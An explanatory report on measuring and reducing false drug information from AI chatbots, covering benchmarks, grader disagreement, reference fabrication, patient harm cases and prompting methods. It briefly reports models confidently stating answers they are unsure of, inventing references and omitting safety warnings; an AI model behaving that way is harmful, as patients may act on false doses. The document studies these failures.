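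Lucky guesses inflate scores on questions with a single right answer. A model that can reliably answer 75 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from five options will get about 80 right. The researchers also told the models to reply with letters only, which is a bigger problem for measuring hallucination. A model could pick the correct option and, if asked to explain, support it with a false dose or an invented mechanism. Listing the options also makes the questions easier than a patient's, since a patient doesn't supply the correct answer alongside four wrong ones.

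Models may also have seen some of the exam questions in training. Huang and colleagues found no complete copy of the exam on public websites and no model that could reproduce any of 30 sampled questions word for word, but they could not rule out that models had seen fragments of it.

### Free answers and realistic cases

Experts can judge a full answer, including its explanations and warnings. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information* reports several early results of this kind. In one study, ChatGPT-4 reached 83.8% accuracy on dosage recommendations. In another, its classifications of drug safety in kidney disease matched those of Micromedex, a commercial drug reference, in 81.4% of cases, compared with 64.5% for ChatGPT-3.5. A third study compared ChatGPT with a drug information centre and found that ChatGPT was only 50% accurate. Developers have since replaced these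 models, so the figures are now mainly useful as a baseline.

More recent studies often use rating scales, which are hard to convert into error rates. For example, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, asked the same five brands of chatbot 55 real questions about HIV medicines. Experts rated the answers for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reliability. DeepSeek had the highest combined score, 4.47, and ChatGPT the lowest, 3.41. Because accuracy is only one part of the combined score, a clear and thorough answer that gives the wrong dose can still get a fairly high score.

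Raters may also favour a model they like. To guard against this, Isleyen and Aydemir (2026), in *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, hid which model had written each of 108 answers about drugs in oral surgery. Their raters were one specialist and one trainee, who might reasonably differ on what counts as a serious mistake.

Simulated and real cases test whether a model applies a drug fact without being asked for it. RxSafeBench contains 1,063 cases with a contraindication and 1,380 with an interaction. Among commercial models, the best scores were 45.8% on contraindications, by ChatGLM-Turbo, and 30.4% on interactions, by GPT-4. *RxSafeBench* attributes the lower score to implied interactions, which a model has to infer from several drugs and the patient's circumstances. Both models have since been superseded, so these figures are not current error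 rates.

The most realistic evidence comes from *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), which examined a system that reviewed the medicines of patients in England's health service. For 25 patients, the system reasoned sensibly from false facts. It misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, three times, implying once that the tablet contained the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, once that it was a calcium channel blocker and once that it was an opioid. For 11 patients, it applied thresholds that contradicted UK guidelines, apparently because it had learned that a threshold existed but not its value.

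These factual errors made up 14% of the system's failures, which suggests that a model with perfect recall of drug facts would still make many mistakes in practice. Because the 14% is a share of failures rather than of all reviews, it doesn't show how often the system stated something false.

### Splitting answers into claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on it loses information. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *DAHL*, built an early automated test that gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. They used GPT-4 to write exam-style questions from 2,519 biomedical research papers and kept 8,573 that a reader could answer without seeing the paper. Pharmacology is one of the 29 subject categories. The scoring then works as follows:

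1. A program removes repeated sentences, unfinished sentences and any copy of the question from the model's answer.
2. GPT-4o splits the remaining text into single claims.
3. A second model, Llama 3 8B with access to web search, labels each claim true or false.
4. The program divides the number of true claims by the total for each answer, then averages the results over all answers.

In symbols, with N answers, of which answer i contains tᵢ true claims out of nᵢ:

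DAHL score = (1/N) × (t₁/n₁ + t₂/n₂ + … + t_N/n_N)

Every answer has equal weight, whatever its length. If one answer has nine true claims out of ten and another has one out of two, the score is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70, although 10 of the 12 claims, or 83%, are true.

GPT-4o scored 0.94, so about 6% of the claims in an average answer were false. The best open model, Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights, scored 0.90, and the smallest Qwen-2 scored 0.76. Most of that improvement came below 7 billion weights, and going from 7 billion to 72 billion raised the score by only 0.013. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. The open models tested were base versions, which lack the later training that chatbots receive.

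The method ignores omissions and counts a wrong date the same as a wrong dose. It also excludes answers such as "I don't know" and any answer in which the checker labels even one claim "unknown", so the score may leave out the answers that are hardest to verify.

Measured accuracy also depends on how a text is split into claims. Human annotators divided "The patient is completely unconscious and immobile" into two claims, while GPT-4o kept it as one. If the patient is unconscious but can move, the human split gives one true claim out of two, and GPT-4o's gives none out of one. Seo and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of claims GPT-4o and a human annotator produced, but similar totals don't prove that the claims matched.

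Two people scored 99 answers by hand, and their scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the automated ones. The automated scores therefore account for only about 30% of the variation in the human scores (0.55 squared). They may be good enough to separate a very good model from a very poor one, but they are weak evidence about any single answer.

### Checking references

References are easier to check than most claims because an article either exists or doesn't. Aljamaan and Malki (2024) asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical topics. Google's Bard produced none. Of the 500 references from the other five, 33.8% had an incorrect title and 61.6% failed a check for relevance to the topic. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing did worst, while Elicit and SciSpace, two tools for searching research papers, made very few errors.

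De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, repeated the exercise in March 2026 with four free chatbots and prompts in Italian. They requested 360 articles on aflatoxins, hospital cleaning and vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV). The chatbots returned 273 items, but only 190 of these took the form of journal articles, and 128 were correct in every detail. The success rate therefore depends on the denominator:

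| Denominator | Number | Correct in every detail |
|---|---|---|
| References requested | 360 | 35.6% |
| Items returned | 273 | 46.9% |
| Items in the form of articles | 190 | 67.4% |

Grok did best, with 71 correct references out of 90 requested, and Meta AI gave none. Results varied when the researchers repeated a prompt. On HPV vaccination, ChatGPT gave 12 correct references in its first two attempts combined and only one in its third. The free versions ran on models that were already old, including GPT-4o and Grok-2, so the study shows what a visitor without an account received rather than what the best models could do.

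De Caro and colleagues checked the titles, authors, journals, years and identifiers of references. A reference can be accurate in all these details and still mislead, because a real article on a drug may not support the claim that a chatbot attaches to it.

### Models as graders

Human experts are too slow and expensive to check thousands of answers, so many studies use a language model as the grader. For example, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) used one in *Do No Harm?* to assess 1,500 custom medical chatbots from OpenAI's GPT Store. Between 25% and 30% scored below 0.8 out of 1 for factual accuracy. This result covers general medicine rather than drugs specifically, and the percentage depends on the 0.8 cut-off.

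Model graders often disagree. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), five models graded the same 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm. On informational harm, which includes factual errors, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score was 0.40 times the group mean. The framework uses the median of the five scores to limit the influence of any one grader. However, one grader, Ministral-14B, had also generated the answers, and earlier research has found that models tend to prefer their own output.

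Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite a study by Nasser in which model graders agreed with each other barely more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But each grader was consistent with itself, so repeating a test with the same grader can make a result look more reliable than it is.

This affects comparisons between studies. In an invented example, two graders each catch 90% of false claims, but grader A wrongly flags 1% of true claims and grader B wrongly flags 5%.

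| Claims that are actually false | Rate reported by grader A | Rate reported by grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.89% | 5.85% |
| 3% | 3.67% | 7.55% |

If one study uses grader B for the better model and another uses grader A for the worse one, the better model appears to make more errors. Grader B also makes a threefold difference in error rates look like a difference of less than a third. The problem grows as models improve, because false alarms then make up more of the reported error rate.

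Comparing error rates over time is also difficult because researchers may not know exactly which model they tested. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* used the same settings throughout its study period, 3 to 17 September 2025, but the investigators had no access to the exact model identifier or to information about any changes OpenAI made. Rates from different studies are best compared only when the questions, the definition of an error and the grader are the same.

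### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) contains the largest published measurement of errors in health answers. It reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that the share of replies in which automated monitors flagged at least one possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so the fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* described it as a 71% drop in incorrect health statements, which confuses the rate per answer with the rate per claim.

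The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not name the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the models respond to conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, but OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination and that the rates do not apply to ordinary use. The rates also cover all subjects, not just drugs.

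The system card reports health performance separately, using HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by doctors. Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on the version for clinicians, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Answers lose points for omissions and poor communication as well as for errors, so Astra's score doesn't mean that 35% of its statements were false. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI considers the original HealthBench to be close to a noise ceiling, where further differences between leading models reveal little.

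Wizwand's leaderboard *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu* gives a more direct figure for health. In February 2026 it listed GPT-5.2 High with a refuted rate of 2.37 and an uncertain rate of 2.78, presumably percentages of claims. GPT-5.2 has also since been superseded.

Newer models do not improve on every measure. Anthropic reports that, when answering factual questions without access to documents, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 and found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

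### Rare drugs and other languages

It is unclear whether the improvement extends to rarely prescribed drugs. The laboratories' figures do not separate common drugs from rare ones, and the HIV study covered only mainstream treatments. The nearest evidence concerns rare facts about drugs. Rayeed and colleagues found that larger models improved much less on contraindications than on uses, but they compared each drug only with itself, so their results can't show whether models do worse on obscure drugs. The errors about Monomil XL suggest that an unfamiliar brand name can cause mistakes even when its active ingredient is common.

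More evidence exists on other languages, but it is hard to interpret. ChatGPT came last in both Chinese studies, and it trailed Kimi by 17 percentage points on the pharmacist exam. Unfamiliarity with Chinese law can explain only part of that gap. ChatGPT scored 65.8% on regulation but only 66.7% on the paper covering chemistry and pharmacology, where DeepSeek scored 90.0%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese models may have learned from more Chinese pharmaceutical text, but they stress that this is speculation because the companies do not disclose their training data.

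Neither these studies nor the Italian one tested the same questions in English, so they cannot separate the effect of language from that of the model or the subject. They do show that a low error rate for one chatbot in English is poor evidence of how accurate chatbot answers will be for a patient in Beijing or Salerno.

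## How do false drug facts harm people?

An error rate shows how often a model is wrong, but not how much harm its errors do. Medicines are a high-stakes domain partly because an error can do serious or irreversible harm, as when an overdose destroys part of someone's liver. The reader also often can't spot the mistake, since anyone who knew metformin's kidney limit would rarely need to ask for it. Much of the harm is avoidable, though, because there is usually an authoritative source, the drug label.

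Law has the same features to a lesser degree. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had not noticed, but lawyers for the airline they were suing looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. In court, the opposing side has a strong reason to check, and a higher court can often reverse a bad ruling. A patient who asks a chatbot about a dose at home has no opponent to check the answer and can't undo taking an overdose. Checking a dose is also harder than checking whether a court decision exists, because a dose that appears in the label may still be wrong for a particular patient.

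### Patients who act on an answer

False drug facts cause harm most directly when a patient follows a chatbot's advice without asking anyone else. In the best-known case, a 60-year-old American man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks. The bromide level in his blood was 1,700 mg/L, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Bromide was once a common sedative, but American regulators removed it from over-the-counter medicines between 1975 and 1989.

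Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) had no doubt that bromide caused the man's illness, but the chatbot's role is less certain because they never saw his conversation with it. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the model may have given the man accurate information but left out the warning that would have protected him.

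France's medicines agency, ANSM, warned in its November 2026 alert, *Médicaments et traitements*, that advice from an AI can be dangerous. Between 2024 and 2026, the agency received at least eight reports of medication errors and adverse effects linked to chatbots, according to *Automédication par l'intelligence artificielle* (Chauvin, 2026). The patients were between 17 and 89 years old, and about half were 18 or younger. One went to hospital. Some had taken too much paracetamol, and a pregnant woman had taken too much of a migraine drug on a chatbot's recommendation. *Surdosages, erreurs médicamenteuses* (Claereboudt, 2026) reports that most of the eight cases involved dosing errors.

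Press accounts of the alert differ on how far the chatbots were to blame. What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026) describes incidents that followed the use of an AI, without specifying the cause. Loupia (2026), in *L’ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l’IA pour doser les médicaments*, writes that the patients had followed the AI's advice. Dabjat (2026), in *« L’IA ne remplace pas le conseil d’un professionnel de santé », alerte l’ANSM*, describes the advice as erroneous. Even that description wouldn't establish the cause in every case, since a patient can misread a correct answer or leave out something that would have changed it, such as a pregnancy. The link between a false statement and the harm is therefore best treated as suspected. Chauvin also calls all eight incidents serious, although only one led to a hospital admission.

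The eight reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. Nobody knows how many people in France ask chatbots about medicines, although Chauvin cites an OpenAI figure of more than 300 million people worldwide who ask ChatGPT health questions each week. Most people who have a bad reaction never report it, and those who do may not mention a chatbot. Jonniaux (2026), in *L'ANSM lance une alerte après plusieurs erreurs médicales liées à l'IA*, notes that the true number of cases could be much higher.

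Specialists at French pharmacovigilance centres had raised the issue three months before the alert, in a paper whose title attributes such reactions to AI, *When generative AI goes off the rails and leads to adverse drug reactions* (Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, 2026). Their centres, in Toulouse, Lille, Paris, Lyon and Saint-Étienne, assess reports of suspected reactions for the national system. Some of their cases may be among ANSM's eight, so adding the two sets together could count the same case twice. Like other case reports, theirs can give good grounds for suspicion, but proving that a chatbot caused a reaction would require the conversation itself and evidence that the patient would otherwise have acted differently.

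### Prescriptions and medical records

A false statement can also reach a patient through a doctor. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 66% of American physicians used AI tools of this kind. A doctor who asks a model about a dose may notice an error that a patient would miss, but people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This harm is hard to document because a prescription carries the doctor's name and doesn't show that a chatbot supplied the dose.

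Chauvin reports that in one of the French incidents, an automatic translation of a prescription was wrong and the patient received the wrong product. The link between the false output and the error is fairly direct, although Chauvin does not describe any resulting injury.

Medical records are a less obvious route to harm. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record, and often a letter to the patient. Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, warned in August 2026 that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four of the errors. The last column of the table below gives a possible consequence of each error, not a reported one.

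| What happened | What the scribe produced | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor prescribed a drug | The name of a different, similar-sounding drug | The patient takes the wrong drug |
| A doctor neither prescribed nor discussed Prozac | An instruction to continue taking Prozac | Another doctor avoids a useful drug that interacts with Prozac |
| A consultant told a patient to get a repeat prescription for a migraine drug | A summary without that instruction | The patient runs out of the drug |
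| A test found "null demyelination", meaning no such nerve damage | A statement that the patient had demyelination | The patient has needless tests or treatment |

These are mainly failures of faithfulness, because the text differs from what the doctor said or the test showed. But once an error is in the record, later readers treat it as a fact about the patient. A second AI tool that summarises the record correctly will repeat it.

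The scribes clearly caused these errors, but none of the four accounts describes a physical injury, and the accounts don't show how common such errors are. According to *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), Healthwatch began its research after patients complained of mistakes in their records. It then commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and invited the public to share their experiences. This is a reasonable way to discover a problem, but measuring its frequency would require comparing a random sample of notes with recordings of the consultations.

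More direct evidence comes from Ontario, where the auditor general reviewed tests of AI scribes on two simulated consultations. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the scribes the province recommended regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and invented information. The auditor warned that such errors could lead to harmful treatment plans, but the tests put no real patients at risk.

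In a 2025 case in England, an AI tool made by Anima Health produced a summary with false diagnoses, which led to a patient receiving an unnecessary invitation to a diabetes screening. A clinician was supposed to review such output before it entered the record, but Fortune (2025) reported that the practice appeared not to have dealt with the errors. The invitation was a minor harm, but a false diagnosis of diabetes could also have led to a prescription.

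### Safety reports and research

Errors in pharmacovigilance can harm people who have never used a chatbot. Safety teams look for drugs that appear unusually often in reports of a particular reaction, and a common measure is the reporting odds ratio:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d)

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, and b is the number that link it to other reactions. c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. Suppose a database of 100,000 reports contains 1,000 about a new drug, and 20 of these describe liver failure. Of the 99,000 reports about other drugs, 500 describe liver failure. The ratio is (20/980) / (500/98,500), or about 4, which would justify a closer look.

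If a model preparing the reports names a similar-sounding drug instead of the new one in half of the liver cases, the ratio falls to (10/980) / (510/98,500), or about 2. Ten wrong names in 100,000 reports have halved the ratio, and with only ten cases left, a team could more easily dismiss the signal as chance. If it did, doctors would keep prescribing the drug without knowing the risk.

The same mistake can mislead researchers who look for new uses for existing drugs (drug repurposing). *Reviewing the Computational Landscape of Drug Repurposing* (Mou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches safety reports for reactions opposite to a disease. For example, a drug with unusually many reports of low blood pressure might help people with high blood pressure. If a model has attached those reports to the wrong drug, researchers may spend months on a false lead. A model that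 searches the scientific literature could also create a false lead by inventing a link between a drug and a disease.

Laboratory experiments should expose most false leads, so the usual harm is wasted time and money. However, repurposed drugs can skip some early stages of development because they have already passed safety tests for another use. That saves years, but a bad idea can also reach patients sooner than it would with a new compound. Mou and colleagues advise caution with methods based on language models and expect researchers will still need to test the biological mechanism. The risks to safety reporting and research are inferred from how the work is done, and there is much less evidence for them than for the risks of patients using chatbots themselves.

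### Calculating expected harm

For any of these routes, the expected harm from an answer is

expected harm = error rate × chance that nobody catches the error × severity

The simplest measure of severity is the chance that an uncaught error puts the patient in hospital. The example below uses invented figures to compare digoxin, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to a toxic one, with loratadine, a hay fever tablet that rarely causes serious problems at twice the normal dose.

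| | Digoxin | Loratadine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with a wrong dose | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that nobody catches the error | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that an uncaught error leads to hospital | 20% | 0.1% |
| Expected admissions per 100,000 answers | 100 | 2.4 |

In 100,000 answers about digoxin, the model makes 1,000 errors, of which 500 go uncaught and 100 put someone in hospital. The model is three times as likely to be wrong about loratadine, but its errors about digoxin do about 40 times as much harm.

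An average error rate can therefore improve while patients become less safe. Suppose a new model lowers the error rate for loratadine from 3% to 1% but raises the rate for digoxin from 1% to 1.5%. Over 100,000 answers about each drug, the average error rate falls from 2% to 1.25%, but the expected number of hospital admissions rises from about 102 to about 151.

The formula also shows that better checking can prevent more harm than a better model. Halving the error rate for digoxin would prevent 50 of the 100 admissions. Having a pharmacist review the answers would prevent 80 if it reduced the share of uncaught errors from 50% to 10%.

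Multiplying averages can be misleading, however, because the errors that people catch are not a random selection. Suppose half of the digoxin errors are tenfold overdoses. These are very dangerous, with a 35% chance of a hospital admission, but they look so odd that only 10% go uncaught. The other half are slight overdoses, with a 5% chance of an admission, and 90% of them go uncaught. The averages are still 50% and 20%, but the expected number of admissions is now 40 per 100,000 answers instead of 100:

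500 × 0.10 × 0.35 + 500 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 17.5 + 22.5 = 40

If the dangerous errors were instead the ones that looked normal, the total would be 160. The worst error is a fluent, plausible one about a dangerous drug, and a model's confident style makes such errors more likely.

Whether a drug is forgiving also depends on the size of the error. Paracetamol is mild at normal doses, but large overdoses can cause fatal liver damage. That is one reason the French reports are worrying despite their small number.

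### Errors of commission and omission

The formula counts only errors in what a model states. The bromide case suggests that what an answer leaves out can matter more. Wu and colleagues built a test called NOHARM to measure both errors of commission (harmful recommendations) and errors of omission (needed actions left out), with cases based on real requests for advice from generalist doctors to specialists. They prepared it as follows:

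1. They started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care and produced 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. They changed details such as ages and test results so that nobody could identify the patients.
2. Eight language models suggested good and bad ways to manage each case. After merging similar suggestions, the researchers had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug.
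3. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action from 1 to 9. This produced 12,747 ratings. The doctors broadly agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions.
4. Specialists chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an irrelevant illness in the patient's past. This added 1,000 variants.

A good answer should include any action rated 7 or more, so leaving one out is an error of omission, while recommending an action rated 3 or less is an error of commission. Ratings from 4 to 6 are uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. A language model checks each answer against the list of actions, and its verdicts matched doctors' verdicts about as well as doctors' verdicts matched each other.

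The main results cover 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant differences among them. All the models did worse when the researchers changed irrelevant details of a case.

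For comparison, the researchers scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model. An empty answer can cause harm only by omission, so in 37% of cases there was at least one action that all three doctors considered dangerous to omit. Models are therefore better than no advice, which matters for patients who face a long wait for a specialist but is a low standard for those who could see a doctor the next day.

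Across all the models, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. NOHARM gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24. It then calculates precision, the weighted share of recommended actions that are appropriate, and recall, the weighted share of appropriate actions that the answer includes. An answer can therefore be entirely true and still score badly, because leaving out appropriate actions lowers its recall.

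As an invented example, a patient who takes metformin has an eGFR of 25, and the experts' list contains three appropriate actions:

| Action | Weight | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop metformin | 24 | No |
| Repeat the kidney test | 8 | Yes |
| Explain the symptoms of lactic acidosis | 1 | Yes |

Precision is 9/9, or 100%, because both recommendations are appropriate. Recall is only 9/33, or 27%, because the answer omits the most important action. The overall score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

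F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.27) / (1 + 0.27) = 0.43

A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with this answer, yet the patient would go on taking a drug that the label rules out.

Errors of commission don't always involve a false statement either. In one NOHARM case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next infusion slowly, with other drugs to reduce the risk. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one. Its main problem is poor judgement of a risk it described correctly.

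The share of omissions may be somewhat too high. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor might not expect an adviser to spell out. The cases were difficult outpatient problems, so the figures may not apply to emergencies or routine visits. The figures measure potential harm if someone followed the advice as a complete plan. They do not directly measure the number of patients models have injured.

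### Doctors and second models as a safeguard

In practice, a doctor would usually read the model's advice before acting on it. Wu and colleagues tested this with 101 American generalist doctors in a randomised study. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- **Conventional:** internet searches and reference works, but no AI tools.
- **AI-assisted:** a chat window with GPT-5.4.
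- **Any resource:** whatever the doctor wanted, including commercial AI tools.

Doctors scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still lower than leading models did alone. Some doctors barely used the AI. Those who used it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages did not predict a better score. The score gap between doctors who used AI and those who didn't was larger than the gap between the assigned conditions, but this is weaker evidence because the doctors who chose to use it may have differed in skill or had easier cases.

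The chat records show that GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctors left out of their plans. If the doctors had added all of its suggestions to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or the AI as they had used it, so the doctors and the model were evidently missing different things. Discarding good advice is a problem with human checking in addition to the usual worry that people accept false statements.

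A second model can also review an answer. The researchers tried three arrangements: a model revising its own answer, a chain in which one model revises another's, and a group whose separate answers a final model combines. These did not always help, and the results depended mostly on the strength of the final model. Reviewing a different model's answer raised scores by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review, probably because models from different companies make partly different mistakes.

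### What removing false statements would leave

More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM are omissions, so they would remain even if every harmful recommendation were removed from the models' answers. Similarly, factual errors made up only 14% of the system's failures in the NHS medication reviews described earlier.

These figures don't give an exact upper bound on how much better facts could help, because a false fact can also cause an omission. A model that has learned a kidney-function limit of 20 for metformin won't advise stopping the drug at 25. Correcting the limit before the model writes its answer would prevent this omission. A check of only the finished text would miss the error, because the false limit doesn't appear there.

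Some ways of removing false statements could add to the harm. In the metformin example, an answer that includes all three actions scores 100%. If a filter can't confirm the advice to stop metformin and deletes it, every remaining statement is true, but the score falls to 43% and the patient keeps taking the drug.

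## How much does a better prompt help?

A prompt is everything a model reads before it starts to write. It includes the user's question and usually a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Changing a prompt takes almost no effort, and it can lead the model to include a warning it would otherwise have omitted, which a filter on the finished answer cannot do.

### Five techniques

The simplest technique is to tell the model that it may answer "I don't know", which counteracts the habit of guessing that common tests reward. A stricter version sets a threshold, such as "answer only if you are at least 90% sure". Both versions depend on the model's ability to identify which of its answers are likely to be right, and that ability is uneven, as DeepSeek-V3 showed when it gave wrong birthdays for Kalai.

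An instruction such as "check whether anything in the question is false before you answer" is meant for users who are mistaken. It works against a model's tendency to go along with them.

Chain-of-thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A user can elicit it by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. This reasoning affects what the model writes next. Once it has written that the minimum eGFR for metformin is 30 and that the patient's eGFR is 20, "do not start metformin" becomes a likely continuation. A mistake in the reasoning carries forward in the same way. If an argument has four steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all four right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴), unless it corrects an error along the way. Many recent models reason like this by default, so the instruction helps them less.

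Worked examples are sample questions with good answers that the developer puts in the prompt before the real question. They show the model what form its answer should take and how cautious to be. However, the model may copy a detail from an example into its answer, such as the dose of a different drug.

Chain-of-verification makes the model check its own draft. For a question about metformin, it might go as follows:

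1. The model drafts an answer, which gives the maximum dose as 2,000 mg a day.
2. It writes check questions, such as "What is the maximum daily dose of metformin on the US label?"
3. It answers each check question separately, without seeing the draft.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and revises it, in this case to 2,550 mg.

Step 3 separates the checks from the draft because a draft containing "2,000" would make the model more likely to write "2,000" again. However, the same weights produce both, so a false claim that the model has learned firmly will pass the checks.

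Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 claims are false. Of these, 60 are slips that the model would usually get right if asked a separate question, and 40 are errors it has learned. If the checks correct 80% of the slips, they remove 48 errors. If they also make 2% of the 900 true claims false, they add 18, so the total falls only from 100 to 70. Removing the 40 learned errors requires an outside source.

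### One question, two prompts

Take the earlier example of a false premise: "My mother's eGFR is 20, which is fine for metformin. What is the usual starting dose?" With nothing else in the prompt, a model may simply give the dose. An improved prompt keeps the question and adds three instructions:

- Before answering, check whether anything in the question is wrong, and correct it.
- State the kidney limit on the drug's label, compare the patient's result with it, and only then discuss a dose.
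- If you are not sure of a figure, write "I don't know" and suggest asking a pharmacist.

A model that follows these instructions and recalls the label correctly should reply that metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30, so her mother should not start it and should speak to her doctor. But a model that has learned a limit of 15 can follow every instruction and still say that her mother can start the drug, and the added argument makes this advice look more careful.

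The second instruction also names the fact that matters. Few users could supply that fact themselves, so a developer has to put such instructions in the system prompt and word them generally enough to cover thousands of drugs.

### Chain-of-thought on medical tests

The broadest evidence on chain-of-thought in medicine comes from a comparison of 11 models on Med-HALT, a benchmark designed to provoke medical hallucinations. Seven models were general-purpose and four had extra medical training. Three of the benchmark's seven tasks test reasoning by requiring a model to judge a suggested answer that may be wrong, recognise that none of the options is correct, or spot a question that makes no sense. The other four test recall of the research literature, for example by asking for an article's title from its ID number in the PubMed database.

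Chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%, so the error rate fell by at least three quarters.

Med-HALT gives one point for a correct answer and deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more than 20% likely to be right. A random guess among four options earns 0.0625 points on average, so the benchmark slightly rewards guessing even though it is meant to test for hallucination.

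In contrast, *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), a test of 15 models, found that models that reason explicitly, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had a higher overall hallucination rate than the others, although they did better on two kinds of error.

| Type of error | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 68.7% | 64.7% |
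| Faulty logic | 26% | 22% |
| Failure to use the context | 20% | 15.6% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Unsafe recommendation | 12.2% | 14% |

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* attributes the extra logic errors to false premises that enter the reasoning early and spread. This is plausible, but the models it compares also differ in size and training. The Med-HALT comparison is better evidence of the instruction's effect because it tested different prompts on the same model.

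Surprisingly, the general-purpose models in Med-HALT hallucinated less than the medical ones, with a median of 76.6% of answers free of hallucination compared with 51.3%. The test statistic implies that the general-purpose model did better in 27 of the 28 pairings of a general-purpose model with a medical one. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) suggests that training on a narrow set of clinical texts gives a model strong expectations, while broader training leaves it better calibrated.

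Size and age, rather than medical training, may explain much of the gap. An earlier round of the comparison set small open models, including MedAlpaca and AlphaCare with 13 billion weights each, against the leading commercial models from OpenAI and Google. A fair test would compare the same model before and after medical training. The 15-model test found a slight advantage for its two medically trained models, 64% against 67%, so the evidence doesn't show that medical training causes hallucinations.

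### Self-criticism and worked examples

Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, tested a close relative of chain-of-verification on 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. They first collected 348 wrong answers from BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, to serve as examples of what to avoid. One of the error types they describe is a list of discharge medicines that names metoprolol and lisinopril but omits warfarin and atorvastatin. Their procedure then had four steps:

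1. The model answers the question.
2. It looks for the most significant error in its answer, and keeps the answer if it finds none.
3. If it finds an error, the system retrieves a similar case with a wrong and a corrected answer, and the model tries again.
4. The model compares the two versions and rejects the new one if it seems to contain more errors.

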